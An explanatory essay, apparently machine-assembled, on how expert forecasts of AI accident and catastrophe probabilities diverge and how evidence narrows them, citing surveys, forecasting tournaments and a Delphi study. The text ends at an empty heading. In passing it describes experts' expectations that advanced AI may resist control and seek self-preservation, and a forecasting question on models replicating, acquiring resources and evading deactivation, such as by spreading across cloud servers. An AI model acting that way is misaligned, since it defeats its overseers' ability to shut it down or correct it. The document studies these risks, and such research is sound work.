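# Expert Disagreement about the Probability of AI Accidents, and How Evidence Narrows It

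## What an accident probability is and how disagreement is measured

An accident probability measures how likely a certain kind of accident is over a stated period or amount of use. Safety regulators use these numbers to decide whether a chemical plant may keep operating next to a housing estate, and policymakers now ask for them about artificial intelligence (AI). When accidents are frequent, analysts can estimate their probability by counting them. When accidents are rare or have never happened, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts along with their reasons and uncertainty. Experts' estimates can differ widely. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites two groups whose estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI differed 250-fold.

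An AI accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way that its developers and users did not intend. Deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malware, is not an accident, though surveys often combine the two.

### Two experts and one chemical plant

Suppose two experts assess the same chemical plant beside a town. Expert A puts the chance of an explosion that kills 50 people at 1 in 100 a year, and Expert B puts it at 1 in 100,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). If the plant runs for 30 years, the chance of such an explosion is about 26% by A's estimate and about 0.03% by B's. A safeguard that eliminated the risk would save, on average, one life every two years by A's estimate and one every 2,000 years by B's, so A should be willing to spend 1,000 times as much on it.

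The two figures also fall on opposite sides of a regulatory limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limit of tolerable risk at 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site. A's figure is 50 times the limit, so, barring exceptional reasons, the plant would have to change or close, whatever its benefits. B's figure is a twentieth of the limit, so the operator would only have to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The limit is partly a judgement too. HSE based it on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements, and warns that it may not suit very different hazards such as burst dams or crowd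 crushes.

### Counts and degrees of belief

A and B may not mean the same kind of thing by their numbers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed separate words for two ideas that had long shared the name "probability". A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as explosions per plant-year or heads per 10,000 tosses, and anyone can check it, at least in principle. A probability is a degree of belief, a number that describes a state of knowledge. They defined this number using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person would have, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be 632 or less. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow has that same confidence in the horse, even though the race happens only once. Philosophers often use money instead. In the betting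 analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes, a degree of belief of 0.01 means, roughly, that one cent is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens.

People estimating the probability of rare accidents have to mix the two. If the true frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, a single plant would have to run for about 100,000 years, on average, to produce one explosion. Pooling the records of many plants helps only partly. A thousand plant-years without an explosion would almost rule out A's figure, which implies ten explosions in that time. But there is a 90% chance of seeing no explosions if the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, and a 99% chance if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record barely separates B's answer from one ten times higher. The rest of the estimate depends on judgement about how similar the other plants are, how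 good this one's valves are, and what could go wrong that hasn't yet.

Kaplan and Garrick kept both ideas by speaking of the probability *of* a frequency. The expert imagines running the plant for millions of years and draws a curve showing how likely they think each possible accident frequency is. The curve's average gives a single probability, but it can mislead. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that B's figure is right and gives A's figure the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times B's figure even though the expert thinks B is probably right.

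Lohn goes further and argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool where ignorance outweighs randomness, as it does for AI catastrophes. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the probability of rolling a star based on those sides is 1/3. But you have positive evidence for only one star in six sides (Lohn calls this a Belief of 1/6), and up to four sides could have one (a Plausibility of 4/6). By the same arithmetic, the two groups whose AI estimates differed 250-fold could have had equally strong evidence *for* a catastrophe, 0.0005 on a scale of 0 to 1. They would then differ only over the evidence *against* one, at 0.4995 for the sceptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group, with ignorance making up the rest. This is only a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments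 suggest they also weighed the case for catastrophe differently.

Some risk analysts don't accept that randomness and ignorance are different kinds of uncertainty. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) quote one of them, George Apostolakis, who thinks all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and the distinction is a convenience. Either way, one number from each expert isn't enough to show what two experts disagree about.

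### From kitchen fires to reactor cores

Many accidents happen in steps, and the early steps are often easier to count than the accidents. For example, someone leaves a pan of oil on the stove, the oil catches fire, the flames reach the cupboards, smoke fills the flat, and a person who is asleep dies. A failure pathway is the sequence of steps from the first fault to the harm. A precursor is an event early on the pathway, such as the pan fire, that could have led to a death but usually does not. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, such as the probability of a death given that a fire has started. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the accident could have occurred, which for cooking might be measured in household-years.

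The figures for the United States are good enough to put numbers on this. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Cooking Fire Trends (2014-2023)* gives 167,800 fires and 125 deaths for 2023, or one death for every 1,340 fires. With roughly 130 million households in the country, that is one fire for every 775 household-years. Multiplying the two fractions gives about one death per million household-years. In general:

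**accident rate = precursor rate × probability of an accident given the precursor**

If several separate pathways lead to the same accident, each contributes a product of this kind and the total is their sum.

The identity is true by definition, but multiplying the two factors gives a wrong answer if they refer to different precursors. *Comparison of the characteristics of fire and non-fire households* analyses a 2004–2005 telephone survey by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in which households had not reported 96.6% of an estimated 7.4 million fires to a fire department. If the same share of cooking fires went unreported in 2023, there were about 4.9 million of them, and since the number of deaths is unchanged, only about 1 in 39,000 ended in a death. An analyst who multiplied 4.9 million fires by the 1 in 1,340 from the official records would predict nearly 3,700 deaths a year,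 29 times the actual number. Analysts could make the same mistake with records of AI incidents, because the number of malfunctions in a database depends on who reports them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme to study accident precursors. In 1978 a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of the risks from American reactors, urged the NRC to make more use of operational evidence, or field data, which means records of failures and of exposure from systems in real use. The inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident made a similar recommendation, and the NRC set up the programme in response. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts take a real event, such as a plant losing its outside power supply, and calculate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. An event generally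 counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts selected 24 for a closer look.

For kitchen fires, statistics supply both factors as counts, but reactor cores melt so rarely that the conditional probability has to come from a computer model of the plant, and so partly from engineers' beliefs about pumps, valves and operators. Field data can settle how often the outside power fails without reducing two experts' disagreement about how likely a power failure is to lead to a meltdown.

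### Agreement is not accuracy

When people call the risk from a plant "uncertain", they may mean that each expert is unsure, that the experts differ, or that the experts as a group could be wrong. An expert's own uncertainty is the width of their probability distribution over possible accident frequencies. The spread among experts is how far apart their estimates are, measured in orders of magnitude. The group's error is the distance between its central estimate and the true frequency.

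A panel can do well on any of these and badly on the rest. If A and B would each accept anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million as credible, they disagree much less than their headline figures suggest. Ten experts can also all say 1 in 100,000, with narrow ranges, and be wrong by a factor of a thousand if they learned from the same textbooks, ran the same model and left out the same pathway. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study made a similar complaint, that any list of scenarios is finite and the danger lies in the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding an "other" category with its own probability, which analysts can estimate partly from the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. This is sensible, but the estimate is still largely a matter of belief, and experts who share a blind spot may well agree on one that is too low.

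When a panel's spread shrinks, the cause matters. New failure records tend to move estimates towards the true frequency, whereas deference to a confident colleague moves them towards that colleague's estimate. Telling the two apart requires comparing estimates with outcomes, which is possible for kitchen fires because they happen every day, but not for human extinction because nobody would be alive to make the comparison.

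Scholars also disagree about whether spread is a fault. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must assign the same probabilities. On this view, any remaining spread comes from different information or a mistake. Many subjectivists require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their core requirement as coherence, which means that a person's probabilities must fit together so that no set of bets priced according to them guarantees a loss. Two people can be coherent and still have very different priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing a given piece of evidence.

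### Why spread needs a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary scale, A and B barely disagree, because the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is just under 0.01, about the same as between 50% and 51%. But for the town beside the plant, the ratio is what matters, and a logarithmic scale shows equal ratios as equal distances. The step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is as long as the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and each step removes 90% of the remaining risk, as teaching material from the Open University illustrates.

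The scale also suits the precursor identity, because disagreements about the factors add up to the disagreement about their product. Suppose A's estimate of how often a valve leaks is ten times B's, and A's estimate of the chance that a leak ends in an explosion is a hundred times B's. They disagree about the frequency of explosions by three orders of magnitude, one from the leak rate and two from the chance that a leak ends in an explosion. A good count of leaks could settle their disagreement about the leak rate, but would leave the other two orders of magnitude.

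For a larger panel, analysts usually report a median and an interquartile range. Suppose seven experts answer 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The median is the middle answer, 1 in 1,000. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, here from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. That is two orders of magnitude, while the full range is five. If the lowest answer changed from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, neither the median nor the interquartile range would change. The ordinary average is more sensitive to extreme answers. It is about 1 in 61 for this panel, and most of that comes from the one expert who answered 1 in 10.

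A logarithmic scale can't show an answer of zero, and it compresses important differences near certainty. For example, 90% and 99% look almost the same on the scale, but the chance of avoiding an accident is ten times higher at 90% than at 99%.

### A ladder of AI harms

"Harm from AI" can mean anything from a wrongly refused loan to the end of the species, so an estimate means little until somebody says which harm it is for. Four rungs cover most of the range:

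1. A recorded malfunction: an AI system does something its developers and users did not intend, and somebody logs it.
2. An event with dozens of deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions), the threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.
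3. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The institute's version sets a time limit: within five years, over 10% of those living at the outset must have died.
4. Extinction, which surveys sometimes widen to "existential catastrophe" so as to include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

Other surveys set different thresholds for harm. In a study announced by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk on five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the findings and starts the catastrophic level at harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A software fault that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would therefore reach the institute's lower threshold and the top level of the MIT scale.

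There is less evidence about more severe accidents. People can count malfunctions, but nobody has a frequency for extinction. Forecasters can multiply up from the probability of a lesser accident to that of a worse one only if the lesser accident lies on a pathway to the worse one. A delivery robot that blocks a pavement is a malfunction, for example, but a forecaster would have to argue for a connection between it and the death of a tenth of humanity.

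Many surveys also mix accidents with misuse. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about events with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often thought of cyberattacks and of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. The resulting percentage covers both accidents, such as infrastructure errors, and misuse, such as deliberate attacks. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, an analysis of reports in the AI Incident Database, classifies misuse and attacks on AI systems as intentional harm, and AI failures as unintentional harm.

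When an estimate combines accidents and misuse, accident records may not bring experts closer together. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.1% to a catastrophic accident and 5% to catastrophic misuse, while another gives 0.1% and 0.5%. They agree about accidents, but their totals, 5.1% and 0.6%, look like a serious dispute about the safety of AI systems. The whole gap comes from misuse, so no quantity of accident records would close it.

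## Surveys: how far apart experts are on harm from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that asks the same people about more than one level of harm. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

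The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 25% gives roughly a 16% chance of an event by 2031, although multiplying medians is not exact.

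The panel also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert's estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

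Experts disagree about how fast AI will progress, but by these figures that disagreement can't explain much of a large gap between their estimates of harm. Suppose two experts both accept the 2050 medians of 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and ignore anything in between. One is 90% sure that progress will be slow, so their overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. The other is 90% sure that it will be rapid and gets 4.6%, about three times as high. Even if each were certain, the estimates would differ only by a factor of five. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred must also disagree about what happens within a scenario.

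In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But only some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who believes this can expect many events with 50 deaths and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, because they think the smaller events are unlikely to be followed by one that large.

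### Cybercrime and catastrophe

A median leaves out how much the panel's members disagree. On the panel's earlier questions, disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variance in their forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty made up the rest. Cybercrime is a natural place to check whether a good record brings experts closer together, because the FBI publishes the losses people report to it each year. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

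For 2031, the median expert in the ninth wave predicted cybercrime losses of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. That upper quartile is only a third above the median, or about an eighth of an order of magnitude. The scenario also affects the cybercrime forecast much less than the catastrophe forecast. Going from slow to rapid progress raises the predicted losses by 52%, but raises the predicted probability of a catastrophe by 2030 more than twelvefold.

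The FBI series must be part of the reason. Every panellist starts from $21 billion and would need strong reasons to predict $2 billion or $2 trillion for next year. Forecasters have no comparable record of AI catastrophes against which to check an answer of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

Still, the comparison is imperfect. The $93 billion measures experts' uncertainty about the losses rather than their disagreement with each other. Much of the crime is fraud, so the series provides evidence about misuse but hardly any about accidents. It also covers only the losses that victims report, whether or not AI was involved.

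Another difficulty is that the cybercrime question asks for an amount and the catastrophe question asks for a probability. A small disagreement about an amount can imply a large one about the probability of an extreme. Suppose one expert's median for 2031 is $70 billion and another's is $93 billion, and both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale with the width that the panel's figures imply. The medians differ by a third, but the first expert's chance of losses above $300 billion is about 1 in 3,600 and the second's is about 1 in 370, a tenfold difference. If the institute had asked for the probability of a cybercrime disaster instead of the yearly total, the panel might have looked much more divided, even with the same FBI series to work from.

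### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older study by the same institute, shows the gaps between individual forecasters more clearly. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants first made forecasts privately, then compared reasons in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Because forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored for decades, they also rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

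The forecasts stopped at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people think now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the headline results. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were:

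| Extinction from AI by | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The gap between the two groups is widest for 2100 when measured in percentage points, but for 2030 when measured in orders of magnitude. I wouldn't read too much into the factor of 200, because some superforecasters may have used a figure like 0.0001%, or one in a million, simply to mean "no".

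Whether AI stands out as a subject of dispute also depends on whether disagreement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The institute reported that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But the median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a ratio of 7.4, almost the same as for AI.

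Answers within each group varied far more than the medians suggest. Of the 29 AI experts who estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, most gave answers spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. The AI experts' highest answer for 2030 was about 10 billion times their lowest answer above zero. Among superforecasters, the highest answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest above zero.

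Differences across much of this range hardly matter. Few decisions would change if the chance of extinction were 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a billion, and nobody has made enough such forecasts to show that they can tell the two apart. The range from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty is narrower on a logarithmic scale, but disagreement within it has much larger consequences.

### Four months of debate

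The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement. Ezra Karger, the economist who led the study, described mixed results in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Some exchanges were useful, with one participant pointing out a fact that another had missed. In unproductive ones, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence.

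The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger put little weight even on this narrowing, since news during those months could also have changed people's forecasts. Dropouts could also have shifted the medians. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

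Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and could not be shown wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

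In the interview, Karger gave a more charitable explanation for the short-run agreement. A flat line and the start of an exponential curve look much the same, so people who sincerely expect very different things by 2100 may agree about next year.

The tournament's format may also partly explain why the disagreement persisted. Participants argued in written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. The tournament is good evidence that months of written comments don't settle this dispute, but weaker evidence about whether better-organised discussion would.

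### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The researchers then questioned people from the same sample again, using a different format. They showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". According to the tournament report, the median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The first is a drop by a factor of 750,000, though the respondents had received no new information about AI, viruses or nuclear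 weapons.

The lower figure may not be what people really believe either, because the examples may have pulled the answers down just as percentages had pulled them up. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several respondents picked the lowest number still on the list. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific number. The experiment also introduced the examples and switched from percentages to odds at the same time, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

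By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would divide an estimate by about 750. The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored the experts, because it listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%.

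### A panel of 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the five-level scale of harm in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts divided their probability among the five levels for each risk they knew about. Assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030.

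The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed. With four times as many experts, it would be about half as wide, even if they disagreed just as much. The experts disagreed most about the ends of the scale, and they disagreed more when a risk had no precedents.

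The 21.5% is hard to reconcile with LEAP, whose experts gave roughly a 16% chance that, by 2031, *any* AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophic harm from a single category of risk, where catastrophic means something like a million deaths or $100 billion. This is probably partly because the Delphi figures are averages, which a few high answers can pull up, while LEAP's are medians. The Delphi scale also counts intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

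Readers also can't add up the individual risks to get the overall chance of a catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be little more than 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely risk. The experts didn't estimate the overall chance, and the study cautions against inferring it.

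The categories don't separate accidents from misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and plain failures. AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, is closer to an accident. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment at about 17%, or 9% if organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

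### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements instead of asking for probabilities. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and they expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

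The clusters agreed on some points. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The clusters differed much more on the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics averaged 2.9.

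Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern could explain their knowledge. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

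### Who answers, and what they are answering

Selection is a problem for all these surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Suppose 40% of the people on such a list are worried about AI, and 15% of them reply, compared with 7.5% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be about 10%, but 57% of the replies would come from worried people. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from recruitment rather than expertise. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people may join such a movement because they find its arguments convincing.

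People also round their estimates to different numbers. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. At the other end, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of tournament respondents answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions. Most of them were superforecasters, and they may only have meant that the risk was too small to bother with.

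Experts may also have different events in mind. In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths. LEAP's threshold is about 80 times higher. People who share a threshold can still disagree about whether AI caused the deaths. Some LEAP forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, the first group might count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and the second as a pandemic, and their probabilities would differ even if they expected the same future.

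None of this settles who is right, and track records haven't helped much so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that none of the extinction figures comes from a validated method, so policymakers shouldn't treat them like other quantitative forecasts. The objection is specific to existential risk, and one of the essay's two authors advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

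Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a newer project that tries to connect the extremes to observable events. In this project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems estimate the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These figures are not far from those of LEAP's experts, but the systems may have learned from the same published estimates, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The smaller disasters are more useful for testing forecasts, because some may happen within a few years, and the number that occur can be compared with the number each forecaster expected.

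## Experiments: what debate and conditional questions change

Participants in the 2022 tournament changed their forecasts little, possibly because they debated through slow written exchanges, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results of this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%.

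Participants each spent 25 to 100 hours over eight weeks (the median was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for the concerned group). They argued on a forum and held a one-to-one video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

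The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, a change of less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. Some of that change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

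The medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%, still a 32-fold difference, so the dispute isn't only about whether a few people would survive in bunkers.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged with each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or different things in the longer run. Or they might disagree about something much broader than AI, such as what kinds of argument to trust.

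### Did they misunderstand each other?

The two groups mostly seem to have understood each other's arguments. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other side's arguments was close to what that side wrote itself. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and that the case for AI risk is too theoretical.

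The sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out at least one argument. A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that it omitted one concerned participant's point that *survival* requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues variously call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" and "strong". I think "moderate" is more accurate, since a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing.

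### Looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate. The organisers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and ranked them by how much each answer would change people's estimates, weighted by how likely that answer was. An event that would greatly raise everyone's estimate but almost certainly won't happen is therefore a poor crux.

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for about an hour's work each. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

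The question that did most to bring the two sides together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. Will METR or a similar project conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild"? The study illustrates the effect with two participants, under the pseudonyms Yael and Blake:

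| | Before the answer | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

For the best question that 22 people could find in two months, Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5% and Blake put it at 15%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of just under 22 points, about 5% less than before. (The study's own figure, from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, is 5.35%.)

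A "no" would narrow the gap between the two because it would reassure Yael, while a "yes" would widen it. But the effect depends on whose forecasts are compared and whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Across the groups, a "yes" would raise the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median concerned participant at 25%. The gap in percentage points would hardly change, but the ratio would fall from 250 to 25. After a "no", the medians would be 0.1% and 22.8%, and the ratio would still be 228.

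So a yes would narrow the spread far more, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1% chance. A low estimate limits the chance a sceptic can consistently give to a large increase. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The question cannot resolve as no before its deadline of 31 December 2030. It could resolve as yes earlier, but people may disagree about whether its conditions have been met. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post was unsure what counted as evading deactivation. It could mean renting servers from several cloud companies, so that other copies replace any that goes down, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. One sceptic objected that a model might only barely have each of the three abilities, and that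 none of them requires it to hurt anyone. Some of the concerned group would find a yes reassuring, because it would show that testers were catching dangerous abilities in time.

### What a fatal AI accident would prove

The candidate crux closest to an accident record was whether there would be "escalating warning shots" by 2030, meaning two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. If these happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave them only a 0.25% chance, so the question ranked low among the candidate cruxes.

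In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37% after such events. In the one-hour version the figure was 17%, below where the group had started. One participant would have gone to 90% and another to 6%. Presumably some of them thought that disasters would frighten governments into acting, as some forecasters on the LEAP panel did. If people who share a general worry can't agree on whether a deadly accident raises or lowers the risk of extinction, even very good accident records are unlikely to bring their estimates of that risk together.

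Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their estimate based on whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the US government required companies to test AI systems before release. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and five named AI alignment researchers for the concerned group. If three of those five researchers halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, and the median sceptic would not change theirs.

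### Agreement over a thousand years
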